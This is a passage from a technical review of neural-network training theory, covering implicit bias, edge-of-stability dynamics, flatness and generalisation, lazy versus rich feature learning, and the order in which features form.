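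The weights approach their final direction very slowly, with the remaining distance shrinking like $1/\log t$ while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about 1,000 but only halves the remaining distance. This is one reason a classifier can still improve with training long after it stops making errors on the training data. Meanwhile, the average loss on held-out data may rise, because larger weights make the remaining mistakes more confident.

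The result holds for linear classifiers and, in a restricted setting, for one layer of a deep network. It also depends on the optimiser. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, instead maximises a margin measured with absolute values. Soudry and colleagues note that the optimiser Adam also changes which solution training favours.

### Learning rate and sharpness

So far we have assumed that steps are small enough to treat training as a smooth path, but real learning rates are often too large for that. The relevant quantity is sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives.

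On a one-dimensional loss $\frac12 Sx^2$ with sharpness $S$, a gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $x$ with $(1-\eta S)x$. If $\eta = 0.01$, the critical sharpness $2/\eta$ is 200. At a sharpness of 190 the factor is $-0.9$, so $x$ changes sign at each step while it shrinks. At 210 the factor is $-1.1$, so $x$ still changes sign but grows without limit. If neural network training behaved the same way, it would either keep the sharpness below 200 or diverge.

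In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10 at this learning rate, using every training example in each step. The sharpness climbed to 200 by about step 2,900. The weights began to swing back and forth, and the loss rose. Then the sharpness dropped below 200, the swings died down, and the sharpness started to climb again. For the rest of training it hovered around 200 while the loss fell over the long run. This regime is called the edge of stability.

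A quadratic approximation cannot explain the drop, but one more term in the expansion does. At a distance $x$ from the centre of the swing, the gradient contains the extra term $\frac12 x^2 \nabla S$. Since $x$ appears squared, the term has the same sign on both sides, so it doesn't cancel over a full swing. Each step therefore also pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and larger swings push harder. Averaging over the swings gives a smooth path:

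$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\,\sigma^2(t)\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

This equation describes ordinary gradient descent with tiny steps, plus a penalty on curvature. The strength of the penalty, $\sigma^2(t)$, is the variance of the swings. It is zero while the sharpness is below the threshold of $2/\eta$, and at the threshold it takes exactly the value that stops the sharpness from rising further. A more general version of the equation covers cases where several directions become unstable at once. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the equation tracked the actual weights closely over long stretches, whereas the version without the penalty drifted away from them once the sharpness reached the threshold.

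The learning rate is thus a source of implicit bias, because it limits the curvature of the solutions that training can converge to. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) had already reported that lowering the learning rate during training makes the sharpness rise again, up to the new limit. But the derivation of the smooth path is informal. It covers only training on the full dataset at every step, and it does not explain why sharpness tends to rise.

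### Do flat solutions generalise better?

Many researchers have suspected that flat solutions, those with low sharpness, predict new data better. The idea has some appeal because weights that tolerate small changes can be rounded, and a network with coarsely rounded weights has a short description.

The main objection is that sharpness depends on which weights represent the function. Consider a single hidden unit with incoming weight $b$ and outgoing weight $a$, trained to output 1 when the input is 1. Any positive pair with $ab = 1$ fits, and all such pairs give the same output for every input. The sharpness at a fitting pair is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for $(1, 1)$ and 100.01 for $(10, 0.1)$. Every network of rectified linear units, including the small CIFAR-10 classifier, allows this rescaling, so it can make a network that generalises well arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions.

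Sharpness in the two-weight model also depends on how the weights are written. With plain weights, every fitting solution has a sharpness of 5. When each weight is written as a difference of squares, the lowest sharpness available is 40 at $(0, 2.5)$, 36 at $(1, 2)$ and 20 at $(5, 0)$. The flattest solution is $(5, 0)$, which is sparse but has the largest weights of the three. A learning rate above 0.05 puts the stability threshold below 40, so gradient descent could no longer settle at $(0, 2.5)$. Sharpness therefore affects where training can end, but whether that helps on new inputs depends on the true rule.

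The objection doesn't rule out a correlation between flatness and generalisation among networks trained in similar ways, since ordinary training does not apply arbitrary rescalings. But even the flattest solutions can generalise badly. Theorists have studied a task in which the label depends on whether two of the inputs have the same sign. All the flattest two-layer networks generalise on this task if the first layer has no bias terms, but if it has them, at least one of the flattest networks fails on every unseen input.

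A curvature penalty can also be useful for reasons unrelated to test error. Cohen and colleagues found that optimisers which adjust their own step sizes move towards flatter regions, where they can take larger steps and so train faster. Simon and colleagues consider it an open question how such penalties change the trained network.

### Optimiser or architecture

In all of these results, the optimiser plays an important part in selecting the solution. According to a rival account, the volume hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that generalise badly. If so, almost any method that finds a fit will probably find one that generalises well.

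Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, first showed that a network can fit its training data and still generalise badly, by deliberately training a small network to fit 11 examples while getting five test examples wrong. Ordinary training did not reveal such solutions. They then replaced gradient descent with methods that use no gradients. The simplest, guess and check, draws random weights until a draw fits the training data. They reported test accuracy comparable to that of SGD, but only on very small training sets, where such searches are feasible. If a random network had an independent, even chance of classifying each example correctly in a two-class problem, fitting 20 examples would take about a million draws and fitting 100 would take about $10^{30}$.

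In an earlier comparison using a more realistic network, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained an image classifier called VGG13 with 11 gradient methods and two other methods. Every version generalised far better than a linear model, although results differed between optimisers. This is evidence against the idea that only SGD has the right bias, but the differences between optimisers could still matter in practice.

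The architecture's prior offers an explanation for why good fits might be common. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023; published in Nature Communications in January 2025), by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, examines Boolean functions, which map strings of zeros and ones to a zero or a one. With seven inputs there are 128 strings and therefore $2^{128}$ functions, nearly all of which have no short description. A learner that was equally likely to pick any of them would almost never pick a simple one. According to the University of Oxford's summary in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI’s Hidden “Occam’s Razor” for Simplified Solutions* (2025), the networks' preference for functions with short descriptions exactly offsets the exponential growth in the number of complex ones. As a rough picture, there are about $2^K$ functions with descriptions of $K$ bits, so a network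 would have to weight each by about $2^{-K}$ to offset their number.

The team also changed the function that determines each unit's output. The altered networks still favoured simple functions, some slightly less strongly and others slightly more, but they generalised noticeably worse even on simple targets. On complex targets they sometimes did no better than guessing. Mingard notes that simplicity does not explain why some architectures work better than others on particular data. The summary also does not show how much of the preference would remain for large networks on photographs or text.

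In a direct reply to Chiang and colleagues, Peleg and Hein found confounding factors in the original comparison, according to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025). In Peleg and Hein's own experiments, guess and check generalised worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks. Extra width helped only gradient descent, whereas Chiang and colleagues had found that it helped both methods.

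Alexander and colleagues then proved that the answer can depend on the network's width and depth. They studied matrix factorisation, using guess and check with weights drawn from standard random distributions. Guess and check gets worse as the layers become wider, until its result is no better than a random draw that ignores the data, but it improves towards perfect recovery of a rank-one matrix as layers are added. In their small experiments, with 5 by 5 matrices and 15 measurements, gradient descent did well at every width with linear and tanh units, but less well with a variant of the rectified linear unit.

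Width has this effect because the entries of the random matrix become nearly independent in a very wide network, so measuring some combinations of them reveals almost nothing about the rest. The same is true of the plain two-weight model. If someone draws both weights from a standard normal distribution and keeps the pairs that fit, the remaining pairs centre on $(1, 2)$ but spread along the line of solutions as widely as they would without the example. Depth has the opposite effect because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one before any training, which happens to suit the target.

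The width theorem excludes rectified linear units and assumes a fixed tolerance for fitting the data, so guess and check might still work with a stricter tolerance. The depth theorem covers only linear networks with a rank-one target, and it rescales the random weights in a way the width theorem does not.

In October 2026 the other side gained a theorem for rectified linear networks. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose weights someone draws uniformly from all those that fit the data, within fixed bounds. If a much smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ could also explain the data, then the share of new inputs on which the large network is wrong is, with high probability, at most of order

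$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and constants. A large network can imitate the small one by using only $w$ units in each layer. It has to fix the weights that enter those units, roughly $wW$ per layer, but the weights into all the other units can take any value. With $W = 1{,}000$, $D = 10$ and $w = 10$, that means fixing about 100,000 weights and leaving nearly 10 million free. Imitations of simple networks therefore fill an enormous volume.

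This theorem is compatible with the result about width because Madhow and Wang's bound grows with $W$. For a fixed amount of data, the bound guarantees nothing once the network is wide enough, which is the case where Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check fails. The bound is also loose for realistic sizes. In the example above, with 50,000 training examples, $wWD/n$ alone is 2, so the bound rules out nothing. If a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the guaranteed error grows in proportion to $W\varepsilon$, so at width 1,000 the bound is uninformative even when only one label in a thousand is wrong.

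Architecture can make good solutions common enough for a blind search to find them on small tasks, but gradient descent does better than blind search in at least some wide networks. The evidence therefore supports neither side's strongest claim. The contributions of architecture and gradient descent are hard to separate. In the two-weight model, for example, gradient descent starting near zero finds the sparse solution only because the weights are written as differences of squares.

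### Measuring the room around a solution

Sharpness is a poor measure of how much room a solution has, since it depends on rescaling and looks only at the steepest direction. The local learning coefficient measures volume directly. Let $w^*$ be a minimum of the loss, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. For small $\varepsilon$,

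$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ and $m$ are constants and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. A smaller $\lambda$ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens. For one weight with loss $w^2$, $\lambda$ is $1/2$, and for loss $w^4$ it is $1/4$. At a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, the first leaves an interval of length 0.0002 and the second one of length 0.02. An ordinary bowl in $k$ dimensions has $\lambda = k/2$, and each direction in which the loss stays exactly flat lowers this by a half. Smooth, reversible rescalings change $c$ but not $\lambda$, so the pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ have the same coefficient despite their very different sharpness.

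The coefficient $\lambda$ comes from singular learning theory, which builds on work by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. In Bayesian learning, which weights each parameter setting by how well it explains the data, the share of probability near a solution falls roughly like $n^{-\lambda}$ with the number of examples $n$. If two solutions fit 50,000 examples equally well and their coefficients differ by 1, the one with the smaller coefficient gets about 50,000 times as much probability. The blog post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* uses this theory to argue that broad basins in the loss alone do not explain generalisation.

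However, gradient descent does not draw weights in proportion to their Bayesian probability, so it may not end at a solution with a small coefficient. In the two-weight model, every fitting solution has $\lambda = 1/2$, whether the model uses plain weights or differences of squares. The coefficient is therefore the same at $(1, 2)$ and $(0, 2.5)$, although gradient descent reaches one or the other depending on where it starts.

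## What a feature is and when a network learns features

In the two-weight model, the scale of the starting weights determined which solution gradient descent reached. In a larger network, that scale also affects whether training changes what the hidden layers compute or leaves them almost as they were and mostly reweights their outputs. Only the first outcome counts as feature learning. Researchers disagree about how to measure it, partly because they use the word "feature" for several things.

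### Four meanings of "feature"

A feature can be a property of the input that predicts the label, such as blue sky in photographs of airplanes. In this sense, a feature exists in the data whether or not any network computes it. The word can also mean the activation of a single hidden unit, or a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. A layer can represent more features than it has units if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

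Features can also be defined through kernels, the similarity measures from earlier sections. Any hidden layer defines a kernel, computed by multiplying two inputs' activations unit by unit and adding up the products. This kernel splits into components called eigenfunctions, each a function of the input with its own strength. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) compare a definition based on these components with one based on directions and one based on the gradients of the output.

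These meanings can come apart even in a layer with two units. Let $s$ measure how much sky an image shows and $w$ how much wing, each relative to its average. Suppose the units compute $h_1 = s + w$ and $h_2 = s - w$. Neither unit tracks sky alone, but half their sum is exactly $s$, so sky is a direction in this layer without being a unit. The layer's kernel is

$$h_1h_1' + h_2h_2' = 2ss' + 2ww'$$

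where the primes mark a second image. If sky and wings vary independently, and sky varies more, the kernel's components are sky and wings. If they vary equally and usually appear together, the components are $s+w$ and $s-w$, although no weight in the network has changed. And if only wings predict the label, sky is not a predictive property at all, but the layer still represents it. The working definition used so far, a property that the network computes and can use, is closest to the direction, because the output layer can read off any direction with suitable weights.

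### The neural tangent kernel

The lazy regime has an exact mathematical description, which starts from a first-order expansion. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, and let $\theta_0$ be their starting values. Near the start,

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Now take one gradient step on a single training example $x'$ with label $y'$, using the loss $\frac12(f-y')^2$. The parameters move by $-\eta\,(f(x')-y')\,\nabla_\theta f(x')$. Putting this into the expansion gives the change in the output on any other input $x$:

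$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. Correcting the network's answer on one photograph of a frog also shifts its answer on a second if $K$ is large for the pair, but not if $K$ is zero.

If the expansion stays accurate throughout training, the gradients keep their starting values. The network then behaves like a linear regression whose inputs are the entries of $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, one per parameter. Training chooses how much weight to give these entries but cannot change them. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the known closed form for the result of training an infinitely wide network to the end with squared loss:

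$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,\big(y-f_0(X)\big)$$

Here $X$ is the set of training inputs, $y$ their labels and $f_0$ the untrained network. The prediction is the untrained output plus a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, with weights that exactly correct the errors on those inputs. Because the kernel is fixed, the labels affect the weights but not the similarities, and in this sense the representation is fixed too. If the starting kernel is more sensitive to sky than to wings, no number of labelled photographs will reverse that.

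### How the output scale separates lazy from rich training

Whether the expansion stays accurate depends on how far the parameters have to move. The smallest model that shows this has one hidden weight $w$ and one output weight $a$:

$$f = \alpha\,(a w - 1)$$

Both weights start at 1, so the output starts at zero, and training has to raise it to 1. The two weights have equal gradients, so they stay equal and end at $\sqrt{1+1/\alpha}$. The kernel, $\alpha^2(a^2+w^2)$, therefore grows by a factor of $1+1/\alpha$.

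| Output scale $\alpha$ | Change in each weight | Final kernel divided by starting kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 41% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 232% | 11 |

All four versions fit the target. At $\alpha = 100$ the weights barely move, and the starting kernel describes training almost perfectly, so training is lazy. At $\alpha = 1$ or below, the kernel changes substantially, so training is rich. Larger starting weights have the same effect as a larger $\alpha$. For example, if both weights start at 10 and the output is $aw - 100$, each weight again moves by only 0.5%.

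A wide network usually multiplies its output by a factor that depends on its width. Suppose 10,000 hidden units each contribute to the output, and the network multiplies the total by one over the square root of the width, or 0.01. If each contribution changes by 0.01 in the helpful direction, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. The wider the network, the less each contribution has to change to produce this effect. If the network instead multiplies the total by one over the width, or 0.0001, each contribution has to change by 1 to produce the same effect, however wide the network is.

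As Simon and colleagues recount, early theorists of wide networks used the square-root scaling because it stops signals from vanishing or exploding at the start of training. The theorists then found that in the limit of infinite width, the hidden representations barely change while the output changes a great deal. Scaling by one over the width instead allows the hidden representations to change. An infinitely wide network then starts with an output of zero everywhere, but each gradient step can still change that output substantially.

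The maximal update parameterisation extends this idea to networks of any depth. It specifies how each layer's starting weights, output multipliers and learning rates should depend on width. As the network gets wider, each training step still changes every hidden layer noticeably, but the activations don't grow out of control. This lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

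This choice made a large difference in a word-embedding task. According to St-Arnaud and colleagues, Greg Yang and Edward Hu trained networks on text and tested whether the hidden activations for words could solve analogies. The infinitely wide lazy network scored close to zero because its embeddings stayed as random as they were at the start. The network with the maximal update parameterisation did significantly better.

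St-Arnaud and colleagues object that this result depends on a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. They trained a two-layer network of rectified linear units under the square-root scaling and measured how far its last hidden layer moved. The average total distance was 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at 30,000, although the largest movement of any single unit averaged only about 0.10 at the smaller width and 0.14 at the larger. They also proved that in the infinite-width limit, the inner product between two inputs' hidden activations still changes during training.

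This is a fair correction to the claim that nothing moves in a lazy network, but it does not overturn the distinction. The theorem shows that the inner product changes, but not that the change is large relative to the inner product. In the experiment, the largest single-unit movement grew with width, whereas lazy theory predicts it should shrink. These networks may therefore have been far from the limit.

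Simon and colleagues showed the difference between the regimes in a small experiment, reproduced from an earlier study by Lénaïc Chizat and others, in which one network, the student, learns to copy another, the teacher. The teacher has three hidden units and takes two-dimensional inputs, so each unit's incoming weights form an arrow in the plane. The student has 200 hidden units, and its output is multiplied by $\alpha/200$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, in the rich regime, the student's arrows grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions, so the student learned the teacher's internal structure. At $\alpha = 30$, in the lazy regime, the arrows hardly moved although the loss fell, because the student could imitate the teacher's output by combining its 200 random arrows. The published plot shows the paths of the weights but not the errors on new inputs, so we can't tell from it which student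 predicts better.

### Targets that depend on a few directions

Many researchers have assumed that more feature learning means better generalisation. The best evidence for this comes from targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. One example is a staircase function such as

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

in which each term adds one variable to the previous product. With 100 inputs, there are 161,700 different products of three variables. A kernel that treats all inputs alike has to spread its data over all of them. A network that finds the three relevant inputs only has to learn a function of three variables.

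Göring and colleagues compared fully connected networks with regression using the same networks' NTKs. On staircase functions, and on functions of a few weighted sums of the inputs, the two methods had similar errors up to about 1,000 training examples. With more data, the network's error was lower by orders of magnitude. They also list a large class of targets for which the number of examples kernels need grows as a high power of the input dimension, or exponentially with it, while networks need far fewer. On CIFAR-10, however, a convolutional network improved at about the same rate as its kernel up to around 10,000 examples.

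Feature learning can also help on inputs from a region that the training data left out. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, trained networks on pairs of angles, with each angle given as its sine and cosine. The correct answer was 1 if exactly one angle lay in the upper half of its circle, and 0 otherwise. They held out one block of angle pairs during training. Networks with small starting weights answered correctly in that block, while those with large starting weights did not.

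The incoming weights explain why. Whether an angle lies in the upper half depends only on its sine, and the rich networks learned to ignore the cosines. Angles of 60 and 120 degrees have the same sine, so what a rich network learned about one carried over to the other. The lazy networks kept random mixtures of all four inputs, so they represented the two angles differently.

The rich networks were more robust to noise in the surrounding state space, but noise that changed the angles affected both kinds about equally. This toy task suits feature learning particularly well because two of its four inputs are irrelevant by design. The held-out block also makes it a test of performance under a mild distribution shift rather than of ordinary test accuracy.

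### Images and smooth targets

On ordinary image benchmarks, however, lazy networks can generalise better than networks that learn features. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) compared very wide, fully connected networks in the two regimes. The lazy networks had lower test error on three image datasets, including CIFAR-10.

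Petrini and colleagues attribute the problem to sparsity. When a wide network learns features from small starting weights, its hidden units cluster around a limited number of directions, as the student's arrows did around the teacher's. The output then depends on relatively few distinct units, each with a sharp bend where it switches on. In a lazy network, the units stay spread over all directions, so their bends blend into a smoother function.

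To work out the cost, they considered smooth random targets on the surface of a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The test error falls as $n^{-\beta}$ with the number of examples $n$. If the target is smooth enough, their formulas reduce to

$$\beta_{\text{lazy}} = 2 + \frac{2}{d-1}, \qquad \beta_{\text{rich}} = 1 + \frac{3}{d-1}$$

In two dimensions both exponents are 4. In five dimensions they are 2.5 and 1.75, so ten times as much data cuts the lazy network's error by a factor of about 316 and the rich network's by about 56. If the target is rough, the exponents are the same because the roughness limits both networks. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but experiments in two, three and five dimensions agreed with it.

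Images have something like this smoothness. A very slightly stretched photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Petrini and colleagues distorted images so that each pixel moved by one position on average, and compared how much this changed the output with how much random noise of the same size did. The lazy networks were less sensitive to the distortions on all three datasets. This fits the explanation but does not prove that the extra sensitivity caused the extra errors.

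The disadvantage is specific to fully connected networks. In modern convolutional networks, learning features improves image classification, and training makes the best networks more stable under small distortions. This agrees with Farné and colleagues' results on cats and dogs. Petrini and colleagues say they cannot explain why sparse features make convolutional networks more stable but fully connected ones less stable.

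### The amount of change and its usefulness

A network can change its representation a great deal without learning anything useful. Göring and colleagues distinguish feature learning strength (how much the representation changes) from feature quality (how much the network improves on its starting kernel). They measured several kinds of strength in networks trained on true labels and on shuffled ones. A useful measure of quality should differ between the two kinds of network, since shuffled labels contain no pattern that generalises.

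For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the change in the NTK did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones. On staircase functions it did, once there were about 3,000 examples, but multiplying the network's output by a constant removed the difference while the test error stayed about the same. The strengths of the last hidden layer's kernel components did not distinguish true from shuffled labels either. These experiments show that the amount of change cannot predict generalisation by itself. They do not show that feature learning is unimportant, and the same paper finds that networks have a huge advantage over fixed kernels on staircase functions.

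Useful features can also form before performance improves. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) proves that for certain teachers, a two-layer network with small starting weights learns which directions matter while its loss stays almost flat. A nearly flat loss therefore doesn't mean that the network has learned nothing.

Some of a network's learning happens in directions that are irrelevant to the label, and this can do harm. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, studied a two-layer student network whose teacher depends on only a few directions of a random input. They split each hidden unit's incoming weights into a part along those directions and a remainder. The remainder cannot help predict the label, but SGD still changes it, because each training example pushes the weights along the example's own component outside those directions, by an amount that depends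 on the current prediction error.

All the units share the same example and the same error, so these pushes are correlated and don't cancel in the output the way independent noise in a thousand units largely would. In a simulated network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the largest shared component of the remainder reached a strength of about 63, compared with at most about 4 for the random starting weights. Freezing the directions of the remainder gave better predictions than training them.

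Demir and Doğan's theory assumes smooth units and a new example at every step, so it does not cover repeated passes over a fixed dataset or the rectified linear units in their simulations. The remedy also requires the teacher's directions, which nobody knows for photographs. But the result shows that a network can learn useful and harmful features at the same time, so increasing feature learning overall may strengthen both.

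### Over-alignment and the best strength

If both regimes have drawbacks, the best setting may lie between them. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, tested this on image classifiers. They define feature learning strength as the inverse of the output multiplier $c$, so a small $c$ means strong feature learning. They trained several standard convolutional networks with many combinations of $c$ and learning rate, and compared only the networks that reached more than 99% training accuracy.

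An intermediate strength gave the best test accuracy for every network. In one CIFAR-100 setting, the best accuracy was 53.57% with the default multiplier of 1 and 59.76% with a multiplier of 1/16. The default was therefore too lazy, but accuracy fell again when even smaller multipliers made training richer. The experiments do not show how large the gain would be with data augmentation or adaptive optimisers, a limitation that Yeom and colleagues acknowledge.

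To explain the drop at high strength, Yeom and colleagues analysed a two-layer network that separates two noisy clusters of points. With small starting weights, training has two phases. In the first phase, the hidden units turn towards the average of the training examples in their class, while the loss hardly falls. In the second, the loss falls quickly and the units' directions stay almost the same. The smaller the starting weights, the longer the first phase lasts and the more closely the units line up with the training average.

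The training average is only an estimate of the true direction. Suppose the true direction has length 1, each of 100 coordinates has noise with standard deviation 1, and there are 400 examples per class. The noise in the average then has a length of about $\sqrt{100/400} = 0.5$, which tilts it about 27 degrees away from the truth. A classifier that follows the average exactly gets 18.6% of new points wrong, compared with 15.9% for the best possible classifier. Yeom and colleagues call this over-alignment. With 40,000 examples per class, the tilt is only about 3 degrees and the extra error almost disappears. (These clusters are noisier than the theorem allows, but they show the same effect.)

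Larger starting weights let the units end up further from the training average. The possible classifiers then include the true direction but also many worse ones, so the risk of overfitting grows. The best strength of feature learning balances this risk against the error in the training average, and it depends on the amount of data. With abundant data the training average is nearly correct, so the optimum moves towards the strongest feature learning. The theory suggests that the best multiplier should shrink with the square of the number of examples and in proportion to the width, and experiments with five-layer convolutional networks roughly matched this.

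### When feature learning helps

The results conflict mostly because they were obtained under different conditions. Strong feature learning works well when the label depends on a few directions and there are enough examples to locate them, as with staircase functions. Concentrating on a few directions does harm when the target varies smoothly along many directions that the architecture doesn't already account for. For instance, a fully connected network has to learn from training examples that a slightly shifted cat is still a cat, while a convolutional network has part of this invariance built in.

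The starting kernel also matters. If it already suits the task, a network can predict well while barely changing its representation, and changing it further helps little and adds some variance. A lazy network may need an impractical amount of data if the kernel spreads its strength over thousands of irrelevant combinations.

People rarely know in advance which of these conditions hold on real data. Göring and colleagues' comparison with the starting kernel provides a direct check because it measures whether the learned features improve predictions, rather than how far the features moved. Yeom and colleagues recommend tuning the output multiplier alongside the learning rate, because in their experiments tuning the learning rate alone missed the best network.

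## The order in which features form

Comparing a trained network with its starting kernel shows whether its features improved, but not when each formed. The order matters because training stops after a limited time. As Rawal and DeWeese (2026) note in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, any part of the target that the network has not learned by then is missing from the final model. The order is easiest to calculate in a linear network.

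### Strong components before weak ones

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied a network with one hidden layer whose units pass on their weighted sums unchanged. Its output is $W_2W_1x$, so it can represent only linear functions. Training is still nonlinear, because the two layers of weights multiply each other.

The correlations between inputs and desired outputs can be split into components, each of which links one direction in the input to one direction in the output with a strength $s$. In a dataset about animals, a component might link the inputs that stand for birds to outputs such as "has wings" and "can fly".

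The calculation assumes squared loss, very small steps, and inputs that are uncorrelated and vary equally. It also assumes that the starting weights are small, equally large in both layers, and arranged so that different components use perpendicular directions in the hidden layer. The components then don't interact. If $a$ is a component's weight into the hidden layer and $b$ its weight out of it, gradient descent gives

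$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab)$$

where $\tau$ is one over the learning rate. The strength learned so far is $u = ab$. By the product rule, it changes at a rate of $(a^2+b^2)(s-u)/\tau$. Since $a = b$, the first factor equals $2u$, so

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u)$$

Growth is slow while $u$ is tiny, then speeds up, and levels off as $u$ approaches $s$. Starting from $u_0$, a component reaches half its strength at

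$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$$

For example, if two components with $s = 4$ and $s = 1$ both start at 0.001, the strong one reaches half strength at about $1.04\tau$ and the weak one at about $3.45\tau$. The loss in the table is half the sum of the squared amounts still to be learned.

| Time (units of $\tau$) | Strong component (target 4) | Weak component (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
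| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

The loss falls steeply, levels off near 0.5, and falls again when the weak component grows. If training stopped at $2\tau$, the network would have learned all of the strong component and 5% of the weak one.

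This order comes from having two layers. With a single layer of weights, each component would follow $\tau\,du/dt = s-u$, and both, starting from zero, would reach half strength at the same time, $0.69\tau$. With two layers, a component grows in proportion to how much of it the network has already learned, so an early lead compounds. Smaller starting weights also move the steps further apart. From a start of one millionth, the half-strength times are $1.90\tau$ and $6.91\tau$, although each rise, once under way, takes as long as before.

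Saxe and his co-authors compared the formula with networks that started from small random weights, without the special arrangement. The data, generated from a branching tree, described 32 items with 1,000 properties each. The formula approximated both linear and tanh networks reasonably well, but they warn that agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

### How hidden units activate in turn

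In a nonlinear network, the hidden units compete to fit parts of the target. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe this competition in a two-layer network with very small starting weights. They call a unit dormant while its weights are near zero and active once it affects the output. All units are dormant at the start.

Let the residual $r(x)$ be the target minus the network's current output. A dormant unit with output $f_i(x)$ has the utility

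$$U_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f_i(x)\,r(x)\big]$$

which measures how well the unit's output matches what the network still gets wrong. Training changes the direction of a dormant unit's weights much faster than their size, because even a slight change can turn a very short vector a long way. Each dormant unit therefore turns towards a direction of high utility while the loss stays flat. Units with higher utility also grow faster, and eventually one of them, or a group that has turned towards the same feature, becomes large enough to matter. The loss then drops quickly as the active units adjust together. Once they can lower it no further, the residual no longer contains the feature they have learned, so the remaining dormant units turn towards another one.

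On each plateau, the weights are close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Researchers therefore call this process saddle-to-saddle learning. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends the account to convolutional and attention-based networks. In this paper, a simple solution is one that needs few hidden neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads.

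Proofs cover only special cases. Kunin and colleagues proved that their procedure matches gradient descent for one family of models, in the limit of tiny steps and tiny starting weights. This family includes the earlier two-weight model written as differences of squares. For fully connected linear networks, they have only a conjecture, which agrees with simulations.

Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, give what they describe as the first rigorous proof for rectified linear units. In their setting, one unit activates at a time and fits every training example on which it is active. When they trained six hidden units on 64 examples, the loss dropped at the times their algorithm had calculated from the data and starting weights alone. But the theorem requires all training inputs to be perpendicular to one another, and at most 3,072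 CIFAR-10 images could satisfy that.

### Depth and the missing steps

The first plateau lasts longer when more layers start at a small scale. Rawal and DeWeese analysed deep networks with smooth units in which the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the rest at a normal scale. Apart from constants, the time to leave the plateau doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$ if $r = 1$. It grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if $r = 2$, and as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ if $r$ is 3 or more. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these factors are about 5 for two small layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four. The total number of layers affects only the constants.

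They also found that a network with a single output starts to learn several features of the target together as it leaves the first plateau, in proportions fixed by the data and the target. This happens because a network with tiny weights is almost linear, and a linear function with one output depends on only one direction in the input. The strong and weak components in the table need at least two outputs. The analysis stops when the network leaves the first plateau, so the features could still separate later.

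In deep networks of rectified linear units, the first escape has a low-rank bias. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that along the best escape direction, the largest singular value in layer $\ell$ exceeds the others by a factor of at least $\ell^{1/4}$, which is 2 at layer 16.

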